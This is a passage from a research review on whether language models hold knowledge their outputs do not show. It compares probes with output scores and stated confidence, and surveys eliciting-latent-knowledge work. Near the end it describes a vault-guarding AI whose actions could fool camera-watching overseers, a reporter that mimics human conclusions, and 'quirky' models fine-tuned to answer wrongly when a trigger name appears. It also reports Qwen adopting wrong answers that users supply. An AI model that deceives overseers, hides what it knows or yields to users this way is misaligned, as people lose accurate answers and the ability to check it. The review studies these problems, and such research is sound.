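Only "deception" suggests that a model holds the right answer while giving another. It was common on just one question set, where the probe also made many errors. Much of the probe's advantage came from better calibration on uncertain answers. A weighted average of the probe's and the model's output probabilities beat the probe alone in four of six cases, so the outputs also held information that the probe missed.

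The probe also had an advantage in the comparison because it was trained on labelled examples and the model was not. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, its answers became more accurate than the probe's on two of the three question sets.

### Counting pairs of answers

Gekhman and colleagues needed a definition of knowledge that applies equally to probes and outputs. They start from a list of right and wrong answers to one question and a method that gives each answer a score. The model's knowledge according to that method is

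K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer).

We can calculate K for P(True) on the Volvo B58 question. Gemma's P(True) was 0.980 for "Volvo Buses" and 0.926 for "Volvo", which are both right. For the wrong answers, it was 0.980 for "BMW Group", 0.941 for "BMW", 0.245 for "BMW engines" and almost zero for "Stellantis". "Volvo Buses" scores higher than three of the wrong answers and ties with the fourth, and a tie doesn't count. "Volvo" scores higher than two. The right answer therefore scores higher in five of the eight pairs, so K is 0.625, compared with 0.375 for the probability of generating the answer and 1 for the probe.

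K resembles AUROC, but Gekhman and colleagues compute it separately for each question and then average the results. A score that reflects only how easy a question is can have a high AUROC over a whole dataset, but its K is zero because it gives every answer to the same question the same value.

By their definition, a model has *hidden knowledge* when a score computed from its hidden states has a clearly higher average K than every score computed from its output probabilities. They tested three output scores: the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True). They used Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. For each question, the list of answers contained the model's greedy answer (the one it gives by always choosing the most likely token), 1,000 sampled answers, and the reference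 answer if it was not already among them.

A probe trained on a model's answers to all kinds of questions might learn only to recognise which questions the model can answer. Gekhman and colleagues therefore trained theirs on questions the model got right. They paired each right answer with a wrong one that they got by making the model's sampling more random.

The probe had a higher K than any output score in all 12 combinations of model and question type. The average relative gap was 40%, equivalent to a K of 0.70 instead of 0.50. It was 57% for Gemma but 14% for Llama. P(True) was the best output score every time, and Llama's gap was small because its P(True) was good. So models can often recognise a right answer that they are unlikely to give.

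In some cases the model almost never gives the answer it knows. On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. On 7.2% of the questions, no sample was right and the model gave the reference answer a probability below 1%, yet the probe ranked that answer above every wrong one. The questions about spouses had about 200 different wrong answers each, on average, so few of these top rankings can be explained by luck.

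This knowledge is hard to use. Choosing the sample with the highest probe score gave 23.7% accuracy, compared with 21.2% for the greedy answer and 22.3% for the sample with the highest overall probability. Adding the reference answer to the samples raised the probe's accuracy to 32.0%, but this requires already knowing the answer.

### A misplaced threshold

A large gap between a probe and a model's answers can also arise simply because the model gives every question the same answer. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave the small model Qwen3-0.6B some premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. Each of the others differed from a valid one by a single change, such as an added "not" or two swapped nouns. The model answered YES every time, so it was right exactly half the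 time.

A probe on the hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, even for logical structures that were not in its training data. But the logit margin of YES over NO separated them with an AUROC of 0.89 without any training. The margin tended to be higher for valid conclusions, but it was above zero for all 1,200 conclusions, so the model answered YES every time.

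Suppose that the margins average 6 for valid conclusions and 4 for invalid ones, and that each group follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Zero is four standard deviations below the average for invalid conclusions, so only about 3 in 100,000 of them have a negative margin. The model therefore almost always answers YES and is right half the time. Yet a random valid conclusion has a higher margin than a random invalid one 92% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.92. If we move the threshold from 0 to 5, halfway between the averages, the model gets 84% of each group right.

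In general, if d is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution,

AUROC = Φ(d/√2) and best accuracy = Φ(d/2).

Neither depends on where zero lies. For Qwen3-0.6B, d was 1.72, which gives an AUROC of 0.89 and a best accuracy of about 80%.

The model's average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Villuri and colleagues chose a new threshold using 29 of their 30 logical structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every structure. Changing only the threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, about the highest that any threshold on the margin could achieve. Using the median margin as the threshold worked equally well and required knowing only that half of the conclusions were valid.

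Four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect, with an accuracy of 81.4%. They moved the model's average margin almost exactly to zero but barely changed how it ranked the conclusions, so they seem mainly to have shifted its threshold rather than taught it logic. When the model reasoned at length before answering, its accuracy reached 90%, higher than any threshold on the original margin could give.

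The offset also depends on the prompt. Villuri and colleagues tested 90 combinations of model, wording and answer labels across five models. Accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero in either direction (rank correlation −0.93), while the margin's AUROC varied much less. A model's accuracy can therefore be near chance with one wording and much higher with another, even though its scores rank the answers about equally well with both.

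### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three cases in which a model's answers are uninformative. In the *miscalibrated* case, the logit margin separates right from wrong but the threshold is misplaced, so moving it corrects the answers. In the *concealed* case, a probe detects information that the margin doesn't contain, so recovering it requires access to the hidden states. In the *absent* case, neither the margin nor the probe detects the information, though a linear probe could miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form.

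Concealment is possible because the margin is itself a reading along a single direction. A model computes the score of each token by multiplying its final hidden state h by a vector for that token, so the margin is

m = (w_YES − w_NO)·h.

Information that lies along other directions has no effect on m. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) takes this approach, using one probe to predict the right option and another to predict the option the model will choose. In the two Qwen3 models, however, the output direction was mostly right and the threshold was wrong. The output direction separated valid from invalid conclusions 75% as far as the probe's direction did in Qwen3-0.6B, and the two did equally well in Qwen3-4B.

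Villuri and colleagues obtained the following results on the logic task and on a second task with mazes.

| Model and task | Answers | AUROC of margin | AUROC of probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, logic | All YES | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| Qwen3-4B, logic | 93.2% right | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| Qwen3-8B, logic | 84.8% right | 0.980 | 0.989 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, short mazes | All YES | 0.587 | 0.704 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, long mazes | All YES | 0.538 | 0.581 |

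The 8B model wrote neither YES nor NO in 113 of its 1,200 replies. Its lower accuracy is unrelated to its threshold. Reading its margin with a fitted threshold gave 94.2% accuracy.

On the logic task, the probe's advantage over the margin shrank from 0.076 to about 0.01 in the larger models. Some knowledge was still missing from their outputs, since the probe was right on 63% of the 82 conclusions that Qwen3-4B misjudged.

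In the logic task, an invalid conclusion may sound odd even to a reader who hasn't seen the premises. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe still scored 0.82. They used the maze task to control for this. In that task, an ant starts at the origin of a grid and makes several moves, and the model has to judge a statement about where it ends up. Each false position was the true endpoint of another path, so the position alone couldn't show that the statement was false. A probe given only the position scored 0.50.

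On paths of four to six moves, both the margin and the probe were close to chance, which is the absent case. This makes the other results more credible because it shows that the method doesn't always find hidden knowledge. On paths of two or three moves, the probe beat the margin by more than on any of the logic tests. This comes closest to the concealed case, though a score of 0.70 suggests that the model had only partly worked out the answer.

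### Clues in the text of an answer

Verification tasks limit a model to answering YES or NO. In most studies of hidden knowledge, models write their own answers, and a probe that reads hidden states at the end of an answer can pick up anything the text reveals. Villuri and colleagues also asked models to write the conclusions themselves and had two other language models grade what they wrote. They then compared probes with a classifier that used ten features of the visible text, such as its length, format and completeness.

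For Qwen3-4B, the text classifier scored 0.95 to 0.97 on new material, depending on how strict the graders were, and the probe scored 0.82 to 0.84. Combining the two did not improve on the text classifier, because the models' wrong answers were often fragments or half-finished conclusions, which are easy to spot from the text alone. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a study of hallucination detectors, similarly found that wrong answers tended to be longer and that length alone often detected them as well as more sophisticated methods did.

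The way researchers grade answers can make this worse. When Villuri and colleagues graded answers by matching keywords, the probe seemed to predict correctness well, scoring 0.86 on new material. But a keyword grade partly measures an answer's wording, so any hidden state that reflects the wording will predict the grade.

The question can also provide clues to whether a model will answer correctly. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, predicted whether a model would answer a question correctly from the hidden states of a different model reading the same question. This generally worked about as well as using the model's own hidden states, because models tend to fail on the same questions. When they tested only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, using a model's own hidden states gave an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none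 on maths.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that hidden states improved predictions of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over features of the prompt, but improved predictions of whether a model would refuse or make something up by 7.4 points. This fits Kumaran's finding that hidden states predicted abstention much better than correctness.

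Comparing answers to the same question controls for difficulty, but a probe can still use clues in the text. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, applied a probe to the first 48 tokens of a model's reasoning about logic puzzles, before it had stated an answer. When one attempt at a puzzle would succeed and another would fail, the probe scored the successful one higher 74% of the time. Kirin also fine-tuned a language model to judge the attempts from the text alone, and it did about as well.

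### What happens to the 40% gap

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the model's output scores. This is a strong objection to any study that compares a probe only with a model's answers, but it applies less directly to K. Gekhman and colleagues computed P(True) from the scores of two letters, A for "correct" and B for "incorrect", so

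P(True) = σ(m),

where m is the logit margin between A and B. P(True) rises whenever m does, so the two rank answers in the same order. Adding a constant to every margin leaves that order unchanged. Gekhman and colleagues had therefore already compared their probe with the margin, and a misplaced threshold can't explain the 40% gap.

The letters may be a problem, though. When Villuri and colleagues replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, the AUROC of Qwen3-4B's margin fell as low as 0.03, which means it ranked almost every pair the wrong way round. Gekhman and colleagues did not see a failure this severe, since P(True) was their best output score, but a different prompt might have improved it. Their definition requires the probe to beat every possible output score, and they tested only three. The gap also varies widely between models, and Cho and colleagues found almost none for Qwen2-7B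 on ordinary questions. The 40% gap is therefore specific to these three output scores and three models, and is not a general estimate of how much knowledge is missing from models' outputs.

Another difference is that only the probe was trained on labelled pairs of answers. Liu and colleagues' experiment with GPT2-XL suggests that fine-tuning a model on the same pairs to judge answers could close some of the gap.

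Clues in the text could also explain part of the gap. The right answers in the probe's training data matched the reference answers exactly, while the wrong ones came from unusually random sampling and may have looked different. Even in the Volvo example, a rule that ranks answers higher when they share a word with the question would order all eight pairs correctly. Training a classifier on the text of the same pairs would show how much these clues matter. The classifier could hardly tell from the form of a name whom someone married, so the clues probably explain only part of the gap.

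### Answers that never come up

The threshold account explains little about the answers that Gemma and the other models almost never generated. A yes-or-no question has only one margin to correct, but the right answer to an open question has to outscore every other possible answer, starting with its first token.

A general bias towards common words would be the nearest equivalent to a misplaced threshold. Ruscio and Thompson (2026) looked for such a bias in eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters in *On the Tip of the Tongue*. The models' average output scores favoured common tokens, but removing the direction linked to word frequency recovered the right first token in only 2–5% of failures. Raising the right token's score to a level typical of the model's successes recovered it in 83–92%. This adjustment requires knowing the answer in advance, and even with it the model completed the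 full answer correctly in only 30–38% of cases.

Ruscio and Thompson also found traces of the right answer in the middle layers. In 27–31% of failures, a trained probe ranked the first token of the right answer above the first tokens of up to eight other answers of the same kind. A control probe trained on random labels did so in 10–15%.

In a different paper also titled *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested without probes for knowledge that models have but don't output. They gave 16 open models the first token of the right answer and let them continue. On English questions with answers of at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors. A random first token made the models less accurate.

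The first token also gives the model a hint, since a model told that an Olympic host city starts with "P" might guess Paris. To test for this, Sok and colleagues compared the right first token with a wrong one that began the same type of answer and to which the model had given about the same probability. Four models were more certain when continuing the right token in 60–67% of cases, where chance would give 50%. So the models recognised the right start to some extent, although they were usually even more certain when continuing their own wrong first token. This result, which doesn't depend on a probe, supports Gekhman and colleagues' claim that a model can hold a fact it doesn't produce.

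It is less clear whether such facts are missing from a model's outputs in general, because Gekhman and colleagues took all 1,000 samples with the same prompt and without reasoning. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) later compared models with reasoning switched on and off. For Qwen3-32B, reasoning nearly doubled the share of hard factual questions with at least one right answer among many samples. Most of these questions required only a single fact. Even replacing the reasoning with "Let me think", repeated many times, raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 20.6% to 26.2%, so part of the benefit came from extra computation alone.

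In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) suggest that apparently hidden knowledge may consist of facts that a model can recall only in the right context. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the passage that led up to it. They counted it as recalled only if the model could also answer four questions about it without the passage, two of which asked for the subject instead of the object. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two of the leading models at the time, had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% of them without reasoning and 11–12% with reasoning.

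## Do the signals move together during a conversation or a chain of reasoning?

Context and reasoning can bring out facts that a model otherwise fails to recall, and they may change its confidence too. This makes a further test possible. If stated confidence, token probabilities and a probe's reading all estimate one underlying confidence c, we can write each measure as

mᵢ = aᵢc + uᵢ,

where aᵢ is positive and uᵢ stands for everything else that affects that measure. An intervention that changes only c moves all the measures in the same direction. If one rises while another falls, the intervention must have changed at least one of the u's. The measures could still have c in common, but one would be a poor substitute for another.

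### Four measures of one conversation

Studies of confidence in conversations usually score each measure against accuracy. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) does this at each turn, and *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) also requires confidence to rise as useful information arrives. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) compares four measures on the same conversations to see whether they move together.

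Tran gave open models short factual questions and then sent a follow-up message in which the user asked again, agreed or objected, and sometimes supplied an answer. Tran measured stated confidence, P(True), the average likelihood of the answer's tokens, and the reading of a correctness probe. The probe was trained on the hidden states of the model's first answers and then frozen, so any later change in its reading came from a change in the hidden states.

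Qwen2.5-7B first answered 119 of 200 trivia questions correctly and 81 incorrectly. The table shows how each follow-up changed its answers and the average change in each measure over all 200 questions.

| Follow-up | Errors corrected | Right answers lost | Stated confidence | Likelihood | Probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 5 | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Agrees | 2 | 8 | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
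| Objects, supplies a wrong answer | 0 | 30 | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Objects, supplies the right answer | 65 | 15 | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

Most of the 15 right answers lost in the last row were grading errors.

Stating the right answer without objecting corrected 57 of the 81 errors (70%), while objecting without offering an alternative corrected 12. Stating a wrong answer overturned 77 of the 119 right answers (65%), and objecting without an alternative overturned 71. Qwen seems to adopt what the user supplies without much checking.

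The four measures did not move together after any of these messages. When the user supplied the right answer, accuracy rose to 84.5% but stated confidence fell. When the user objected and supplied a wrong answer, the measures' ranking as predictors of correctness changed. Before the objection, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56 and the other three scored about 0.85. Afterwards, the AUROC of stated confidence rose to 0.73 and P(True) still scored 0.86, but the likelihood and the probe fell to 0.63 and 0.65. The probe's scores come from questions it was not trained on.

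Only Qwen2.5-7B showed this exact pattern. No other model family showed a fall in stated confidence after all four messages, and in Phi-4 it rose after each one. These results are also exploratory, and neither of the two hypotheses about persuasion that Tran preregistered was confirmed. The broader finding that the measures disagree is better supported, since it held in the other models Tran checked and Kumaran had separated stated confidence from correctness within a single exchange.

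### A probe that rises on wrong answers

When the user asked Qwen2.5-7B to answer again, the probe's reading rose by an average of 0.38 on answers that stayed wrong, while P(True) rose by only 0.01. The reading also rose by 0.64 when the user's correction put a wrong answer right, and fell by about 0.35 when a wrong suggestion overturned a right answer. A signal of truth would also change in these directions in the last two cases, but it shouldn't rise on an answer that is still wrong. Tran concludes that the probe follows the answer the model keeps rather than the truth.

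Part of the rise occurred because Tran first applied the probe to the questions it had been trained on. On those questions, the probe separated Qwen's right and wrong first answers perfectly, so the wrong answers started with very low readings that almost any change in the hidden states would raise. Measured this way, the reading rose on persistent errors in all 24 combinations of model and question set.

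Tran then tested probes on questions they had not been trained on. In Qwen2.5-7B, the reading still rose by 0.32. In Llama-3-8B, it rose by 0.20 when the user asked again and 0.12 when the user agreed. The result did not hold in the other four models. The change was close to zero in Qwen2-7B and negative in Mistral-7B and Phi-4, and in Qwen2.5-14B its sign depended on the message. Even on new questions, wrong answers tend to start with low readings, so a disturbance that pushed every reading towards the middle would also raise them. Tran did not steer the models, so "persistence" describes a correlation found in one model, with some support from a second.

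A frozen probe can also become misleading as a conversation develops. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to recognise factual answers to questions such as whether sound travels through a vacuum. The training included conversations in which the user had declared an "opposite day", so the probe couldn't just track which reply the user wanted. The researchers then replayed conversations in which a model discussed its own consciousness or claimed to be a god. The probe's scores on general science questions stayed roughly the same, but on questions about the conversation's topic, factual answers came to score lower than false ones.

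Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model was playing a role that the conversation had set up. A science-fiction story presented as fiction had a much weaker effect. A probe that works on isolated questions may therefore fail on the questions that a conversation is about.

### Errors that survive a second attempt

Tran also tried to correct the errors that remained after the user asked again. The table shows what share of these errors each kind of message corrected.

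| Model | Errors | Asking again | Fresh chat | Option to abstain | Right answer supplied | Retrieved sentence with the answer | Retrieved sentence without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 78% | 67% | 5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 160 | 1% | 0% | 1% | 89% | 68% | 12% |
| Mistral-7B | 139 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 72% | 76% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 61 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 92% | 69% | 11% |

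Giving Qwen2.5-7B the right answer corrected 75–95% of its errors, depending on the wording. Asking it again for up to ten turns corrected only three of the 81 errors. When Tran offered the option to abstain, Qwen took it on 94% of the persistent errors, but also on 62% of the correct answers it had kept. Its abstentions therefore carried some information about correctness.

Mistral's rates are too high because it sometimes repeated the supplied answer before rejecting it. When a language model scored the replies, the 72% rate fell to 55%. Retrieved sentences that didn't contain the answer also reduced accuracy on questions the models had previously answered correctly, from 100% to between 30% and 78%.

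In two preregistered replications, every message that didn't supply an answer corrected less than 15% of the persistent errors, the limit Tran had set. The highest rate in the first replication was Llama's 14.8%, mostly because Llama had failed to stop at the end of its answers. The highest in the second was about 10%, for an "I don't know" message, though one alternative grading method put Llama's rate for that message at exactly 15%. None of the messages included an instruction to reason step by step, which might have helped. Messages that supplied the answer had high correction rates, but this doesn't show that the models already knew the fact, since Qwen accepted wrong suggestions almost as readily.

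### Noticing a mistake in a calculation

In a chain of reasoning, a model's own earlier mistakes might mislead it. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) tested whether models register such mistakes in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*. They generated 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps and replaced one of the model's earlier replies with a wrong result, such as a number that was off by one or ten times too large. They used four Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and ran Qwen3-4B both with and without reasoning.

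A linear probe separated corrupted problems from intact ones with an AUROC of at least 0.985 in every model, while measures based on output probabilities reached 0.69 at most. Yet the models without reasoning never hedged. When asked to rate their confidence, the models used only two values, and their answers were wrong about equally often at both. Goel and colleagues therefore describe stated confidence as a filter that checks whether an output looks plausible, without assessing the calculation behind it. But the experiment didn't vary how plausible the answers looked, so this account of what the ratings reflect is a guess.

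Detecting the corruption may also require less arithmetic than it seems to. In Qwen2.5-3B, a probe scored about 0.91 on the average of the tokens' representations before any layer had processed them. That average reflects only which tokens are in the text, so the inserted numbers must often have been recognisable on their own. But some of the signal seems more general. Probes trained on four kinds of error recognised the fifth with an AUROC above 0.91, even when the fifth was a result off by one.

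The same probe could not predict whether a corrupted step would lead to a wrong final answer (AUROC 0.47–0.53). This is the paper's central result, but the test was weak. The probe was trained to detect corruption rather than failure, and it gave nearly all corrupted problems a high score, so its scores varied too little to predict much. There were also probably fewer than 30 failures per model, because a failure counted only if the model had solved the intact version of the problem. The models solved only 23–31% of the intact problems, and the published percentages fit a sample of 86 problems.

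Probes trained directly on failure detect it better than a probe for corrupted input does. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports AUROCs above 0.9 for separating wrong reasoning from right in five of nine models, but only 0.67 in a 7-billion-parameter model. Hidden states can therefore contain information about failure that a probe for corrupted input misses.

Goel and colleagues also had the models redo the corrupted step. The probe then flagged 32–39% of problems instead of 96–100%, but accuracy did not improve, so the corruption was probably not the main cause of the wrong answers. They also report that reasoning widened the gap. With reasoning, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on corrupted problems fell from 27.9% to 1.2%, while the probe worked as well as before. However, accuracy on intact problems also fell, from 29.1% to 12.8%. The replies to corrupted problems averaged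 only about 90 tokens, which is very short for a reasoning model, so a length limit may have cut them off.

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) studies models' own mistakes by having the models rate their confidence after each reasoning step. It also concludes that models fail to monitor themselves as they reason.

### What is settled before reasoning begins

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* traces a correctness signal from the prompt to the end of the reasoning. The paper mainly studies Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained to predict news events, usually with the help of retrieved articles. The model answered 302 test questions ten times each. Probes at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, predicted which forecasts would be right with an AUROC of about 0.76. The researchers' final probe, which covers nearly all of the reasoning,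 scored no higher.

Like other probes applied at the end of a question, these give every attempt at the same question the same score. The early signal may largely reflect whether the articles mentioned the answer. The model was right 86–94% of the time when they did and about 30% of the time when they did not, so a probe could do well just by detecting whether the answer was there.

The timing result comes from this one model. The researchers repeated the calibration comparison on GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, where the probes' calibration errors were 0.054 and 0.102, compared with 0.287 and 0.255 for stated confidence. But those probes read the reasoning as well as the prompt, so their results don't show when the signal formed.

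In another experiment, researchers gave a 32-billion-parameter version of the forecaster an empty reasoning section, which forced it to answer at once. On 67% of questions, its immediate answer matched the one it gave most often after reasoning. Its stated confidence with and without reasoning had a correlation of 0.90. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning led to the right answer in 4% of cases and to the same wrong answer in 72%.

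The forecasting study also tested whether the signals move together in the 8-billion-parameter model. In 1,792 cases, the researchers either removed one article or inserted a misleading one. The probe's reading and the model's stated probability changed in the same direction 84% of the time, and the sizes of the changes correlated at 0.57. The written reasoning was less responsive. In 23% of the cases where removing an article moved the forecast by more than 5 percentage points, the reasoning changed no more than it normally does between attempts.

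So the two measures respond to much of the same evidence in this model, even though one is much better calibrated. Tran's results may differ because the intervention was different. Removing an article doesn't change the task's format, whereas a follow-up message also adds a turn and puts the model's earlier answer in the text, which could affect each measure differently.

How early a model settles on an answer depends on the task. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, and trained probes to predict which multiple-choice option the model would finally choose. On questions that mostly require recall, the probes could predict the choice early in the reasoning, well before another language model could tell from the text. On graduate-level science questions, the probes' accuracy started near chance and improved gradually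 as the reasoning went on, especially in DeepSeek-R1. These probes show when a model settles on an answer, not whether the answer is right.

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that probes can predict success in maths and coding before the model writes anything. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, found that a few tokens of reasoning were enough to predict correctness. David also warns that predictions can seem to get worse later in the reasoning, because hard questions make up a larger share of long chains.

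### Confidence before and after solving

Kale (2027), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, measured what solving a problem adds. Kale asked five open models with up to 32 billion parameters for their confidence before and after answering, and trained correctness probes on the hidden states at both points. The average AUROCs were:

| Questions | Stated, before | Stated, after | Probe, before | Probe, after | Distilled predictor, before |
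|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Logic | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Maths | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

Both measures improved after solving, and the probes did better than stated confidence both before and after. For GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kale could collect only stated confidence. Claude's AUROC on maths rose from 0.50 before solving to 0.79 afterwards, while GPT-5.4's rose only from 0.72 to 0.75. On logic, Claude's fell from 0.77 to 0.70, so solving a problem doesn't always improve this measure.

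The last column comes from a predictor that uses the hidden state before the model solves the problem. Kale trained it to match the later probe's output instead of a right-or-wrong label. By these averages, it closed between 53% and 72% of the gap between the two probes. Kale's own figures differ, at 66% for facts, 59% for logic and 32% for maths, perhaps because they average over the models differently.

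This predictor receives nothing from the solution when it is used, so its advantage over the first probe must come from information already in the hidden states that the first probe missed. Comparing probes before and after solving therefore overstates how much of the signal forms during solving. An estimate of whether the model can answer a question seems to be largely present by the end of the prompt. A judgement of a particular answer, such as the confidence that Gemma stores just after its answer, can form only once the model has that answer.

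The wording of Kale's requests may explain some of the remaining gap. The first request told the model to think about the problem's difficulty without solving it, while the second asked only for the probability that its answer was correct. Changing the instructions can have a large effect, since Miao and Ungar's accuracy and confidence directions went from somewhat aligned to opposed when the prompt asked for a solution as well as a rating. Kale's distilled predictors worked on new question sets of the same kind but did not transfer reliably between kinds, such as from facts to maths.

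## Can the gap between the signals reveal knowledge a model does not report?

Nearly all the experiments so far had an answer key, so researchers could check which signal was right. A gap between the signals would be most useful where there is no key and the model knows something people don't. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gave the problem of drawing out such knowledge its name, often shortened to ELK.

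### The diamond in the vault

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes a camera's view of the room and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The system then looks for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow. Some would let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still show a safe diamond. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must contain the information that the camera would stop showing the real room.

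Suppose developers add a *reporter*, which answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" from the predictor's internal state. They can train it only on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. At least two kinds of reporter would answer perfectly on such scenes. A *direct translator* translates what the predictor has worked out about the diamond into human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from watching the video. Their answers differ when tampering fools people, because only the direct translator reports the tampering.

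Neither reporter makes errors in training, so the training data cannot favour the direct translator. If people mislabel some scenes, the human simulator fits the data better because it reproduces their mistakes. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works even in the worst case. They therefore rule out training on easy questions alone because it could produce a human simulator, though they don't predict that it would.

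A correctness probe is a very small reporter, so it raises the same question of whether it reads what the model represents as true or what people would say is true. The question also applies to other kinds of reporter. *Split Personality Training* (2026), for instance, trains a persona inside the model, rather than an external decoder, to report what the model knows.

### Looking for truth without labels

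If human labels are the problem, one response is to do without them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), which relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. They took a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and wrote it out once with the answer "Yes" (x⁺) and once with "No" (x⁻). They recorded the hidden state for each version and subtracted the average for all the "Yes" or all the "No" versions, so that a probe couldn't just detect the last word. Then they trained a linear probe p to minimise the average of

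[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The left-hand term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always gave 0.5 would also make it small, so the formula includes the right-hand term, which is small only when one of the probabilities is close to zero. The formula uses no labels.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was 71.2% accurate. The models' own answers were 67.2% accurate after an adjustment that balanced the two options, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. A test more relevant to ELK put a series of wrongly answered questions before each prompt. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The wrong answers didn't mislead most of the other models, so this evidence comes mainly from UnifiedQA. CCS also doesn't identify which end of its scale means "true", so Burns and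 colleagues used labels to choose the assignment with the higher accuracy.

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that the formula doesn't single out truth. Let h be any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words, coded as 1 or 0. Set p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The left-hand term becomes [h − h]² = 0, and the right-hand term is also zero because one of the two probabilities is zero. A probe that detects whether the number of words is even therefore scores as well as a perfect probe for truth.

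The proof shows that such probes can exist, but not that training would find them in a real model's hidden states. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on the task of judging whether a film review was positive. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt for Chinchilla-70B, CCS's accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. In many training runs, it instead identified the added word perfectly. When a more realistic prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and stated her opinion of the review, CCS predicted her opinion.

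Simple methods that find the largest difference between hidden states, with no consistency requirement, behaved much like CCS. This suggests that CCS finds whatever feature is most prominent. Farquhar and colleagues expect later unsupervised methods to have similar trouble distinguishing what a model knows from what a character it is simulating would believe.

### Models trained to err on cue

To test whether labelled probes do better, researchers need a model that has the right answer but gives a wrong one. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, made 96 such models by fine-tuning eight models on each of 12 tasks. Each "quirky" model answers correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and makes a systematic error when it contains "Bob". When the task is addition, for example, a model given a "Bob" prompt accepts a sum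 only if its first digit is one too high.

They trained probes only on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. On Alice's prompts, the right answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could learn to follow either. Mallen and colleagues measured which it had learned by the share of the performance gap that it recovered:

(AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The ceiling comes from a probe trained and tested on Alice's prompts with the right answers. The floor comes from a probe trained to predict Bob's answers and scored against the right ones. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between the two. It recovered 75% when trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. Its AUROC in that test was 0.79, compared with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

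Probes in the middle layers usually kept tracking the right answer, but some in the later layers switched to tracking what the model was about to say. CCS recovered 54% of the gap when fitted on Alice's easy questions and only 15% when fitted on all the questions. This is discouraging because CCS needs no labels, and the point of such a method is to use questions nobody can label.

Mallen and colleagues also built a detector that learned the usual pattern of probe readings on Alice's easy questions and flagged deviations. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. It did worse on tasks where fine-tuning had barely changed the model's answers, so it wasn't merely detecting the name "Bob".

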